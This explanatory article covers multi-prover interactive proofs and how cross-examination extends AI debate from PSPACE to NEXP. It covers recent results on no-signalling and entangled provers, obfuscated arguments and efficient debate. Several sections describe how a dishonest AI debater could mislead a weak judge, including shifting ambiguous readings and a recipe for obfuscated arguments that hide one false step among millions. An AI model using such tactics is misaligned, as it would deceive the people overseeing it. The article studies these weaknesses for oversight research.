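# Multi-prover interactive proofs and cross-examination in AI debate

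## What separated provers can prove to a weak verifier

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides between them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that debate can answer any question in the complexity class PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. In *Writeup*, a report on work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues added cross-examination, in which a debater questions independent copies of its opponent. In theory, this extends debate to a larger class, NEXP. Computer scientists had reached NEXP about thirty years earlier with a weak verifier who questions two provers kept apart.

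### Problems, proofs and verifiers

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by the resources needed to solve or check them as the input length *n* grows. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. One example is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Such a colouring may be hard to find, but it is easy to check. MA is a slightly looser class whose proofs are also short and written, but whose checker may toss coins and err with a small probability.

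PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A typical one is working out who wins a board game of limited length under perfect play. A program can try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory. NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs of exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. An input of 300 bits may need a proof of 2³⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. NEXP contains PSPACE, and theorists believe it is much larger.

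An oracle answers questions, but nobody can inspect how it works. In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier that can toss random coins questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and that it cannot trust. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness is the highest probability with which any prover can make it accept a false one. Common thresholds are 2/3 for completeness and 1/3 for soundness, and repeating the proof widens the gap between them.

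Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP∗ = RE*, illustrate this with a prover who claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, so the prover is right half the time. The protocol has completeness 1 and soundness 1/2, and the prover sends a single bit. Around 1990 Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that the problems with one-prover interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

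### Two provers who cannot talk

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, introduced interactive proofs with more than one prover. They wanted proofs for cryptography that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim and don't rely on unproven assumptions about which computations are hard. In their model, the provers may agree on any strategy beforehand and share random bits. Once the questioning starts, each prover can communicate only with the verifier and cannot see the verifier's exchange with the other prover. Ben-Or and colleagues compare this to checking the alibi of two suspects held in separate rooms.

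MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can decide in this way. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that two provers can do whatever any larger number can. *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* (Holden and Kalai, 2019) summarizes the method. The verifier sends one prover the questions meant for all *k* provers, sends the other prover one of those questions, picked at random, and checks that the two answers to it agree. In 1988, it was still an open problem whether two provers could prove more than a single prover could.

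A small example shows where extra power might come from. Take two true-or-false variables, *x* and *y*, and four clauses: (*x* or *y*), (*x* or not-*y*), (not-*x* or *y*), (not-*x* or not-*y*). They cannot all be true, and every assignment of values breaks exactly one of them. Setting both variables to true, for instance, breaks only the last. Suppose that the provers claim to have an assignment that satisfies all four, and that the verifier has time to check one clause. (With four clauses it could of course try everything.)

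If the verifier picks a random clause and asks a single prover for the values of *x* and *y*, the prover always avoids being caught. It hears the clause before it answers, so it can invent values that fit, such as both true for (*x* or *y*) and both false for (not-*x* or not-*y*).

With two provers, the verifier asks Prover 1 for both values in a random clause and asks Prover 2 for the value of one of the two variables, chosen by coin toss. It accepts if Prover 1's values satisfy the clause and the provers agree on the variable they both answered. Prover 2 is told only "*x*" or "*y*", not the clause, so its strategy is a fixed answer for each variable. These answers form an assignment, which breaks one clause. The verifier picks that clause with probability 1/4. Prover 1 must then either give values that break the clause, which the verifier rejects, or contradict Prover 2's assignment on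 at least one variable, which the verifier detects with probability at least 1/2. The verifier therefore catches the provers with probability at least 1/8. Shared coin tosses do not help them, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones and does no better than the best of them.

Thirty-five rounds played in sequence bring the chance of escape below one per cent. The provers may even confer between rounds, since the bound of 1/8 applies to each new random question. If the verifier sends all the questions at once, however, the rounds need not behave independently. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser withdrew two claims from an earlier version of *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* after they discovered this.

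### Why spot checks fail on a very long formula

Problems in NEXP lead to formulas of the same kind that are too long to write out. The input to the problem Succinct-SAT is a small circuit that describes an exponentially large formula. Given the number of a clause, the circuit outputs the three variables in that clause and whether each is negated. The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Succinct-SAT is complete for NEXP, so every problem in NEXP translates into it in polynomial time. The translation treats the run of an exponential-time checker as a huge table with one row per step. Each cell depends on only a few neighbouring cells, so small clauses can express that the table records a correct, accepting run.

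The verifier could still play the clause game on such a formula, because it can compute any clause from the circuit, but it would learn almost nothing. If the best assignment violates one clause in 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier picks a violated clause with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and no feasible number of rounds would make finding one likely.

Spot checks work when a false claim causes errors in many places. Ji and colleagues give the example of a network with a prior guarantee that either its points can be split into two camps so that at least 90% of links join points in different camps, or no split achieves more than 60%. The verifier picks a random link, sends each prover one of its two ends, possibly the same one, and asks which camp that point is in. The answers should match if both provers received the same point and differ otherwise. Honest provers pass with probability at least 0.95 if a 90% split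 exists, while no provers pass with probability above 0.9 if every split achieves at most 60%. The verifier's work grows only logarithmically with the size of the network, but the test needs the guaranteed gap between 90% and 60%, and Succinct-SAT has no such guarantee.

### The proof that MIP = NEXP

In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991), Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two provers can prove any statement in NEXP to a polynomial-time verifier, which settled the question Ben-Or and colleagues had left open. The proof rewrites the assignment and the clauses so that a single broken clause affects almost everything the verifier might look at. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach, in *Affine Relativization* (2017), regard this "gap amplification" as the real content of the theorem.

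The rewriting starts with the assignment. Give each of the formula's 2ˢ variables a name of *s* bits, so that the assignment is a function *A* from such names to 0 or 1. Then let the coordinates of a name take values other than 0 and 1, drawn from a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. (The remainders modulo a prime are an example.) There is exactly one way to extend *A* to all these new points that keeps it multilinear, meaning of degree at most one in each coordinate. In the small example one bit is enough to name the variables. Let *x* have the name 0 and *y* the name 1. The extension is then

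*A*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)·*A*(0) + *t*·*A*(1).

For "*x* true, *y* false" this gives 1 − *t*, and for "both true" it gives 1 everywhere. The two assignments differ in one of two places, but their extensions differ everywhere in the field except at *t* = 0. In general, two different multilinear functions of *s* coordinates agree on at most a fraction *s*/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

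The clauses also become arithmetic, with multiplication replacing "and" and subtraction from 1 replacing "not". This gives an explicit polynomial *g*(*w*), where the *m* bits of *w* identify a clause together with some bookkeeping for the circuit. The polynomial is zero exactly when the clause holds, and it uses *A* at only three points. The assignment satisfies the formula if *g*(*w*) = 0 for all 2ᵐ values of *w*.

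The verifier then has to combine these 2ᵐ conditions into one. Babai and colleagues first do this over the integers by adding up squares, since a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. In a finite field, nonzero squares can add up to zero, so they instead have the verifier pick a random field element α, read each *w* as a number between 0 and 2ᵐ − 1, and check whether the products *g*(*w*)·αʷ add up to zero. If any *g*(*w*) is not zero, the total is a nonzero polynomial in α of degree below 2ᵐ. In a field with more than 2ᵐ⁺¹ elements, such a polynomial vanishes for fewer than half of the possible α, so even one broken clause in 2¹⁰⁰ makes the total nonzero more than half the time. A similar check confirms that *A* takes only the values 0 and 1 on the original names.

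The verifier cannot add up 2ᵐ terms, so Prover 1 states the total and defends it in the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had developed for a single prover. For example, working modulo 101, let *h*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁. Its values on the four 0/1 inputs add up to 3, but suppose the prover claims 4.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in *x*₁ that remains after summing over *x*₂. The true one is 3*x*₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the claim, so the prover sends something false that adds up to 4, say 4*x*₁.
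2. The verifier draws a random value for *x*₁, say 10. The two polynomials agree only at zero, so the prover now has to defend a total of 40 when the true one is 30.
3. The verifier asks for the polynomial in *x*₂. The true one is 10*x*₂ + 10, and the prover has to send another false one, say 20*x*₂ + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 40.
4. The verifier draws *x*₂ = 7. The prover's polynomial gives 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The verifier works out *h*(10, 7) = 80 for itself and rejects.

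A lie about the total forces a lie in every later round, unless a random draw hits one of the few points where the false polynomial and the true one agree. With *m* variables and degree at most *d* in each, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most *dm*/|F|.

The verifier can do the last evaluation alone in the proof for PSPACE, but not here, because the final step requires the values of the extended assignment *A* at three random points, and *A* is exponentially large. The verifier has to ask the provers for those three values, which are useful only if they come from a single multilinear function fixed in advance.

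Babai and colleagues devised a test for multilinearity. The verifier picks random lines along which only one coordinate changes, asks for the values at several points on each, and checks that they fit a linear function. A multilinear function always passes. The difficult part of the paper is proving that a function that passes with good probability must agree with some multilinear function at all but a small fraction of points. Ito and Vidick (2012), in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers*, describe a version with three players over a finite field, and put this fraction at roughly *s*²ε if the players fail with probability ε. Some false entries can always go undetected, but they have little effect because the sum-check protocol ends at random points and seldom lands on one.

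The verifier uses Prover 2 to ensure that the function stays fixed, since Prover 1 alone could adapt each answer to the questions so far. The verifier runs the whole protocol with Prover 1, then picks one of its questions about *A* at random and asks Prover 2 the same question. Prover 2 hears only that question, so its strategy is a fixed table of answers, as it was with the four clauses. If any of Prover 1's *q* answers differs from the table, the verifier detects this with probability at least 1/*q*, and repeating the protocol polynomially many times makes it exponentially unlikely that such cheating will go undetected. Fortnow and colleagues had already proved that separated provers are exactly as powerful as one oracle whose answers cannot change during questioning. Babai and colleagues attribute the increase in power from PSPACE to NEXP to this "seemingly slight difference" between a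 fixed oracle and a prover who adapts.

The argument works only if the clauses are given as an explicit formula that can be turned into arithmetic. MIP = NEXP therefore does not relativise, meaning it can fail when every party has access to the same oracle. Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) showed that it fails for almost all oracles.

### What the provers need, and why they cannot prove more

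The theorem gives the provers unlimited computing power, and honest provers need a great deal of it. A formula may have many satisfying assignments, and both provers must answer from the same one. They can agree to use the first in alphabetical order, but finding it seems to take more than the power of NEXP. The best bound Babai and colleagues could give was an exponential-time machine with an oracle for NP. For problems in EXP, which a computer can solve in exponential time without being given a proof, provers with the power of EXP are enough.

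At the other extreme, if small circuits could compute all the honest provers' answers, a single prover could send those circuits to the verifier, which could then run the questioning by itself. The problem would lie in MA, which Babai and colleagues describe as the class of "publishable proofs". The gain from questioning provers therefore depends on their knowing more than fits in a short document.

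Proving that MIP is contained in NEXP is much easier. *Lecture 26* (Apon) gives a short argument. The verifier runs in polynomial time, so every question and answer has polynomial length, and a table of a prover's answers to every sequence of questions it might receive has exponential length. The provers' tables can serve as the long written proof that membership in NEXP requires. An exponential-time machine checks them by going through every possible sequence of the verifier's coin tosses, looking up the answers and counting how often the verifier accepts.

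With one prover, a program can find the best strategy using polynomial memory, because it can work through the possible branches of the conversation one at a time. With two provers, the program can no longer treat the branches separately, because Prover 2 must give the same answer in every branch where it has heard the same questions, even if Prover 1's conversation differs between them.

### How much depends on the kind of separation

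MIP equals NEXP when the provers share only plans and random bits. Feige and Lovász showed in 1992 that two provers and one round are enough. Even elaborate plans don't weaken the result, because the bound on cheating already covers the best joint strategy. Changing what the provers can do during the questioning matters far more.

A weaker notion of separation, called "no-signalling", requires only that the answers of any group of provers reveal nothing about the questions put to the others. The answers may otherwise depend on all the questions together, even in ways that would require real provers to communicate. In the game with four clauses, such provers can always avoid being caught. If the clause is (*x* or *y*) or (not-*x* or not-*y*), a coin flip decides whether Prover 1 answers "*x* true, *y* false" or the reverse. For the other two clauses, it decides between "both true" and "both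 false". Prover 2 always gives the same value as Prover 1 for the variable it is asked about. The provers always satisfy the clause and agree with each other, yet Prover 2 answers "true" half the time whatever the clause, so its answers reveal nothing about the clause. The verifier loses its whole advantage because that depended on the answers coming from a single assignment.

With two no-signalling provers and one round, the class of problems that can be proved to the verifier drops from NEXP to PSPACE. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, proved that it remains PSPACE even if a rival pair of no-signalling provers argues for rejection. With polynomially many no-signalling provers, still in one round, the class rises to EXP. Holden and Kalai showed that with O(√log *n*) provers it stays within PSPACE if the error probabilities are negligible,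 but they left open most of the range between √log *n* and polynomially many provers.

Quantum entanglement moves the class in the other direction. Entangled provers share particles prepared together, and measuring them lets the provers correlate their answers more closely than any plan allows, without sending a message. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the CHSH game, in which two players each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. To win, their replies must differ if both received a 1 and match otherwise. Players without entanglement win at most 75% of the time, while entangled players can win about 85%. Entanglement might help cheating provers break a protocol, but it also lets the verifier set tasks that only entangled provers can perform. Ito and Vidick showed that essentially the 1991 protocol still works with entangled provers, who can prove everything in NEXP with four provers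 and polynomially many rounds or five provers and one round.

Ji and colleagues then showed that MIP∗, the class of problems whose yes-answers entangled provers can prove to a weak verifier, equals RE. RE is the class of problems whose yes-answers a computer can confirm in finite time, however long. Two provers and one round are enough. RE includes the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no algorithm can decide in general. The proof turns any program into a game that entangled provers can win with certainty if the program halts, and with probability at most 1/2 if it runs forever.

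What entangled provers can prove depends even on how entanglement is described mathematically. In the standard model behind MIP∗, each prover has its own quantum system. A more permissive model places both provers on one system and requires only that the order of their measurements not matter. Lin (2025) proved in *MIP^co = coRE* that two provers of this second kind, again in one round, yield coRE, the class of problems whose no-answers a computer can confirm in finite time. With these provers, a verifier can check that a program runs forever but can no longer check, in general, that it halts.

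## How cross-examination takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP

### Why plain debate equals PSPACE

Irving and colleagues study what debate can decide in principle by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* and giving the two debaters, Alice and Bob, unlimited computing power. If Alice may offer one piece of evidence *x*, *H* can check any yes-answer that has a short proof, which gives NP. If Bob may then reply with *y*, the answer is yes exactly when there is an *x* that makes *H* accept for every *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, because deciding formulas of this kind is PSPACE-complete. Plain debate cannot go further, because a program can work through the possible debates one at a time, as it can with a single prover's conversations.

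A short debate can settle a long calculation, such as a count of primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between 0–7 and 8–15, and says there are four primes in the first half and three in the second. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, and Bob disputes the count for 12–15. She then says that 12–13 and 14–15 contain one prime each. Bob disputes the count for 14–15, Alice has to call either 14 or 15 prime, and the judge checks that one number. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, and *n* rounds are enough for 2ⁿ.

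The same halving works for a computation of 2ⁿ steps if the judge can read its state, which is everything in the computer's memory at one moment. Alice gives the final state and the state halfway through, Bob disputes one half, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

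Many changes to the rules leave debate at PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998) reports in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* that this holds if coin tosses replace one of the players, or if the judge reads only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the transcript. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge who tosses no coins needs to read a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the input's length. One debater writes out every step of the judge's calculation, and the other points to a single error. For a calculation with a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed gate, one for its output and two for its inputs. They call this "cross-examination" too, but it involves no copies of a debater and does not take debate beyond PSPACE (strictly, PSPACE with a short hint for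 each input length).

### Where the halving argument fails

If the state is too large for the judge to read, Alice can only describe it, and her description will be ambiguous. In a simple case from Barnes and colleagues, Alice argues that X is true and that X implies Y. On one reading X is true but does not imply Y, and on another it implies Y but is false. Alice adopts the first reading when Bob challenges the truth of X, and the second when he challenges the implication.

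One question would settle a case like that, but a long computation is harder. In the first round, Bob can still use the exact start and end. One midpoint state follows from the start and a different one leads to the false end, so Bob can ask about a bit on which they differ. Two rounds later, Alice has given only vague descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. Exponentially many readings of the middle may fit the first half, and exponentially many others the second, even if no reading fits both. Bob cannot find the faulty half with any polynomial number of questions. Like the single prover in the game with four clauses, Alice escapes because she hears the challenge before she chooses her values.

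### How separate copies fix the answers

Barnes and colleagues solve this by letting Bob question Alice as she was when she made a statement. Each question goes to a fresh copy of Alice that cannot see the later debate or the other copies' answers. Under their rules, Bob can ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

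They link to a proof for the claim that this reaches NEXP. A commenter who found the proof hard to parse called it "Complexity theory of team games without secrets". In July 2020 Evan Hubinger included the result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which ranks proposals for training safe AI by the hardest problems they could solve under ideal conditions. The list puts imitation of humans at P (the problems solvable in polynomial time), plain debate at PSPACE and debate with cross-examination at NEXP. Four other proposals reach EXP, including recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a system with help from systems trained earlier. That December, Barnes and Christiano repeated the NEXP claim in *Debate update* and added that it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

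The example in the first write-up is a deterministic computation, which by itself would give only EXP. To reach NEXP, Alice's copies must also answer questions about a proof that nobody could find by direct computation. The argument below, for Succinct-SAT, is a reconstruction.

1. Alice claims that an exponentially large formula has a satisfying assignment. The system saves a copy of her at that moment.
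2. Anyone who wants the value of a variable asks a fresh copy. Like Prover 2 in the game with four clauses, the copy hears only the variable and not the disputed clause. Alice's answers therefore form a table with one entry per variable, although nobody ever writes the table down.
3. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the table breaks at least one clause. Bob works out which, and gives the judge its number.
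4. The judge runs the small circuit to find the three variables in that clause, reads one copy's answer for each, and sees that the clause fails.

If the formula can be satisfied, Alice answers from a satisfying assignment, and Bob cannot name a clause that it violates. Even with 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, the judge reads only a 100-bit clause number and three answers. The check works equally well whether Alice's assignment violates one clause or half of them, because Bob names the clause and the judge does not have to search at random.

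In Barnes and colleagues' example, the table contains every bit of every state of the computation. Bob uses it to choose the faulty half each time, until a single step remains that involves only a few bits. If Alice gives the values her copies would give for those bits, the judge can see the step is wrong. If she gives different values, Bob shows the judge a copy that contradicts her.

Alice's copies might also answer inconsistently. Suppose they answer "1" 60% of the time when asked about some variable. Ten copies all give the same answer with probability 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so ten questions expose a contradiction with probability about 99.4%. Copies that answer "1" 99% of the time contradict one another much less often, but they are close to a fixed table. Bob can treat the more common answer for each variable as Alice's entry and look for a clause that those entries break. For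 each of the clause's three variables, he needs at least one of ten copies to give the more common answer, which fails for one or more variables with probability at most 3/1024.

Repeated questions don't hurt honest debaters if their copies never make mistakes. But if a copy gets a particular bit wrong 1% of the time, ten questions about that bit will produce at least one wrong answer almost 10% of the time, and Bob can show the judge that answer and leave out the rest.

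### What Bob has to know

Bob has to know Alice's table well enough to find what may be the only broken clause among 2¹⁰⁰. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does, because the debaters are copies of each other and so share all their knowledge. A commenter objected that copies could rationally spend their computation on different things. If two copies were racing to solve separate puzzles, for example, neither would know what the other had found out. The reply was that the debaters could share activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for a particular input, as well as weights, the numbers that training fixes. This might mean consulting one model twice, once for each side. Details like this were uncertain, according to the reply, but less uncertain than whether anything along these lines would work.

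Unlimited computing power would not be enough for Bob if Alice could keep a secret. In the game with four clauses, each of the four assignments breaks a different clause. If Alice's copies share a randomly chosen assignment that Bob cannot see, he names the broken clause with probability 1/4. Here he could ask for both values first, but with an exponential number of variables he cannot ask about enough of them. The argument therefore needs a game without secrets, as the title of the linked proof suggests.

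The ban on secrets also causes a problem. If Alice always uses the same assignment, Bob does best to name the clause it breaks, but if Bob always names that clause, Alice does best to switch to an assignment that satisfies it. In ordinary games, players resolve such a cycle by playing randomly. Alice's copies cannot randomise together without a shared secret, and if they randomise separately they contradict one another. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, where partners lose unless they make the same move and have no private way to agree on one. They think the game has no equilibrium and that training on it might be unstable. The proof avoids the cycle by having Alice choose a strategy first and Bob respond to it, but training does not guarantee that order.

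### Two ways to find an error

Neither of the 2020 write-ups mentions MIP, and safety researchers did not explicitly compare it with cross-examination until 2025. Both theorems turn a powerful party's answers into a fixed table of exponential size, but they rely on different ways of finding errors in it. In MIP the provers may conspire, so the verifier needs the algebraic encoding to make errors common enough to find at random. In cross-examination Bob points to the error, so the table can hold the assignment without that encoding.

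The judge therefore depends on Bob. If he cannot find the error, or does better by letting Alice win, the judge accepts a false claim. In MIP, no joint strategy gives the provers more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

The encoding has a drawback when the judge is human. Suppose checking a clause includes asking a person whether some paragraph is misleading. The person can judge any paragraph, which a computer stores as a string of 0s and 1s. But the sum-check protocol ends at a random point whose coordinates are elements of a finite field, such as 10 and 7, and no paragraph corresponds to that point. One could extend the person's judgements to such points, but calculating the extension may require their opinion on exponentially many paragraphs. In the proof, the person is an oracle, so it matters that MIP = NEXP does not relativise. The theorem that one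 prover can prove everything in PSPACE does not relativise either.

In debate, the person answers only real questions, and only where the debaters disagree. The proofs that plain debate reaches PSPACE and that cross-examination reaches NEXP therefore both relativise, provided that each question to the oracle is short enough for the judge to ask. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

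Chen and colleagues nevertheless want to do without the second debater, because debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover interactive proof of the efficient kind Chen and colleagues want works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every one of many random oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues did find two kinds of polynomial-time computation for which a single prover is enough.

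The first kind is robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If a computation tolerates 1% of wrong answers, a cheating prover has to falsify more than 1% of them to change the result, and a verifier who checks 500 at random will miss every false one with probability below 1%. The verifier also has to check that the computation would have asked the questions on the prover's list. This is difficult when later questions depend on earlier answers, so the prover first sends checksums that fix the list, and the verifier works back through it one layer at a time. The second kind of computation can use any oracle that is a low-degree polynomial. One oracle query is then enough, though only against provers limited to polynomial time. A database can be rewritten as such a polynomial, but a person's judgement would first have to be collected in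 full.

Chen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require robustness of human judgement, because people make mistakes, and that a majority vote among several people can provide it. This does not help much with their opening example, a long contract in which every passage has to be correct. If several people judge each of 1,000 passages, reversing half the opinions on a single passage, or one opinion in 2,000, is enough to change the verdict. The verifier would need on the order of 2,000 spot checks to catch this, more than it takes to ask one person about every passage. In a debate, the opponent can point to the bad passage.

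### Whether NEXP is the exact limit

The complexity class depends on which debater is cross-examined. If only Alice is, and she argues for "yes", the class is exactly NEXP. As with MIP, her answers fit in a table of exponential length, and an exponential-time machine can check that table against every possible move by Bob.

Barnes and colleagues, however, let either debater question the other. Bob can then support a "no" with a table of his own, and Alice has to find the error in it. The game can therefore also decide every problem in coNEXP, the class of problems whose no-answers have exponentially long proofs, such as whether an exponentially large formula is impossible to satisfy. Since the two-sided game covers both classes, NEXP is a lower bound on its power, and could be the exact limit only if NEXP and coNEXP were equal. Theorists do not expect them to be, although a proof that they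 differ would also prove that P and NP differ.

*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) had already studied games of this kind. Two players with unlimited computing power argue for "yes" and "no" before a polynomial-time referee, who passes on their moves and may hide some of them. A player with imperfect recall has to act with little or no memory of earlier rounds, much like a debater when fresh copies of it answer the questions. The table gives Feigenbaum's summary of the results, including later work by Feige and Kilian.

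| What the players see and remember | What the referee can decide |
|---|---|
| Both see every move | PSPACE |
| Both remember everything, but the referee hides some moves | EXP, with polynomially many rounds |
| Only the "yes" player has imperfect recall | NEXP |
| Only the "no" player has imperfect recall | coNEXP |
| Both have imperfect recall | Known only to within close bounds |

Players in these games may pick a strategy at random and keep the choice secret, so an opponent cannot always predict where the error is. The referee can still decide problems in NEXP, because a "yes" player with no memory is effectively a fixed table of answers, and the referee can run the 1991 protocol on that table without the opponent's help. The same method would work on a debater who keeps secrets, but it relies on the algebraic encoding, so it cannot use a human's judgement as an oracle.

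## What the proofs say when debaters have limited computing power

The results so far assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, but Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have it. They had hoped that a trained model would hold compact representations of problems that would be exponentially large if written out for a person, and that a debate would make it unpack only the parts in dispute. In December 2020 they called this hope overly optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, they wrote, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater's own resources can verify. For debaters that run in polynomial time, those are the problems in MA, a class that theorists believe is far smaller than PSPACE.

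The reason is much the same as for separated provers who give answers that small circuits can compute. Someone could give the judge a short program for Alice, and the judge could then run the whole debate alone, playing that program against the standard one for an honest Bob. Some program for Alice wins if her claim is true, but the honest Bob beats every such program if it is false.

Barnes and Christiano thought the restriction to MA mattered in practice, though they expected readers to find it academic. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They rely on concepts that shorten the argument, and they may trust those concepts from experience rather than proof.

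### Knowing that a flaw exists without finding it

Cross-examination does not raise the limit that the debaters' computing power places on what debate can decide. It commits Alice to fixed answers, but Bob still has to find where they fail. In the argument for Succinct-SAT, he may need to find the one clause among 2¹⁰⁰ that Alice's assignment violates. Checking them all at a billion clauses a second would take about 40 trillion years.

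Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument is long and contains a few wrong steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong, so Bob can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The judge can't reject every argument that gets this reply, because a dishonest debater can give the same reply to a long, correct argument.

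Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a published number of 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know that it is not prime, because a fast test shows this without revealing the factors. Alice argues that it is prime anyway. She picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one claim is false, but if Bob could always tell on which side of X the smaller factor lies, he could find that factor with about a thousand answers. It has at most 1,024 binary digits, and each correct answer would halve the range.

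Questioning copies of Alice does not help Bob here. Every copy answers that the range it is asked about contains no factor, so Bob can predict all of her answers. He knows that at least one is false but cannot find it. After 30 rounds of halving, there are about a billion ranges, and Alice's answer is false for at most two of them.

Bob argues that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the fast test is always right about composite numbers. Alice can reply that one of these two claims must be wrong, though she cannot say which. Bob may be able to help the judge decide by explaining why a flaw in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Barnes and Christiano therefore do not expect this example to cause problems in real debates, but they worry about cases in which the honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

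They also give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend an answer, Alice picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends each of these two claims in the same way.

In formal logic the recipe works exactly. Let F be the false claim that Alice has to defend, and let A, B and C be statements that each have a 50% chance of being true. She claims A, and she claims that A implies F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of her two claims is false. She then uses B to split the first claim in two, and C to split the second. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false.

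| If | then the only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B implies A |
| A is false and B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A is true and C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each claim is false with probability 1/4. After 20 rounds of splitting, Alice has about a million claims, one of which is false.

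Barnes and Christiano ran into arguments of this kind when people debated physics problems. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong, either because the argument is short or because a wrong conclusion would require many flaws.

### Whether theorems about optimal play apply to real systems

A commenter had raised a more general objection earlier that year on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020), which gave an earlier version of the ranking in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. The post credits a proposal with a complexity class if a person limited to polynomial time could trust an optimal model's answers to every problem in that class. The commenter argued that, if P and PSPACE differ, an optimal debater would have to solve problems outside P, which physical machines cannot do. Nobody could therefore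 build an optimal debater, and arguments about optimal debaters would not establish that real ones are safe.

Another commenter replied that the classes are an analogy, in which P stands for whatever people can do. Taken literally, the premises would imply that no machine can solve a problem that people cannot. They would also be wrong about people, who can solve small instances of very hard problems but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. The commenter added that proofs about optimal behaviour can still be informative, just as a proof that a learning algorithm would converge with unlimited resources is a reason to trust it more.

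Hubinger also described the proofs as something like analogies that help show how powerful each proposal is in theory. The objection still applies if the proofs are read that way. RSA-2048 is a single number, and a Bob with realistic resources loses the argument about it even though he knows the right answer. A participant in the same exchange accepted that the proofs do not carry over to real models and said a proposal would need guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

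Optimal play also requires an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only their own. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues doubted that games with cross-examination have one. If they don't, more computing power would not create one.

### Arguments short enough to write out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024) includes limits on computing power in its definition of debate. The honest debater has to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge has to do far less work than either debater. The paper models human judgement as an oracle. The debaters use what they have learned in training to predict the oracle's answers, so only the judge's questions to it take up people's time.

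In this version of cross-examination, the judge too may question the separate copies, and may read only selected parts of the debate. To implement this, a developer could run several copies of a language model, or query one model after removing the earlier messages from its input.

Their theorem covers any computation that takes *T* steps and asks the human oracle questions of length *l*. The honest debater needs time O(*T* log *T*), which means at most a constant multiple of *T* log *T*. The judge needs time O(*l* log *T*) and a number of oracle questions that doesn't depend on *T*. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step by asking the human oracle at most one question. Without cross-examination, the halving protocol also needs a constant number of questions, but the judge's time grows with the memory the computation uses.

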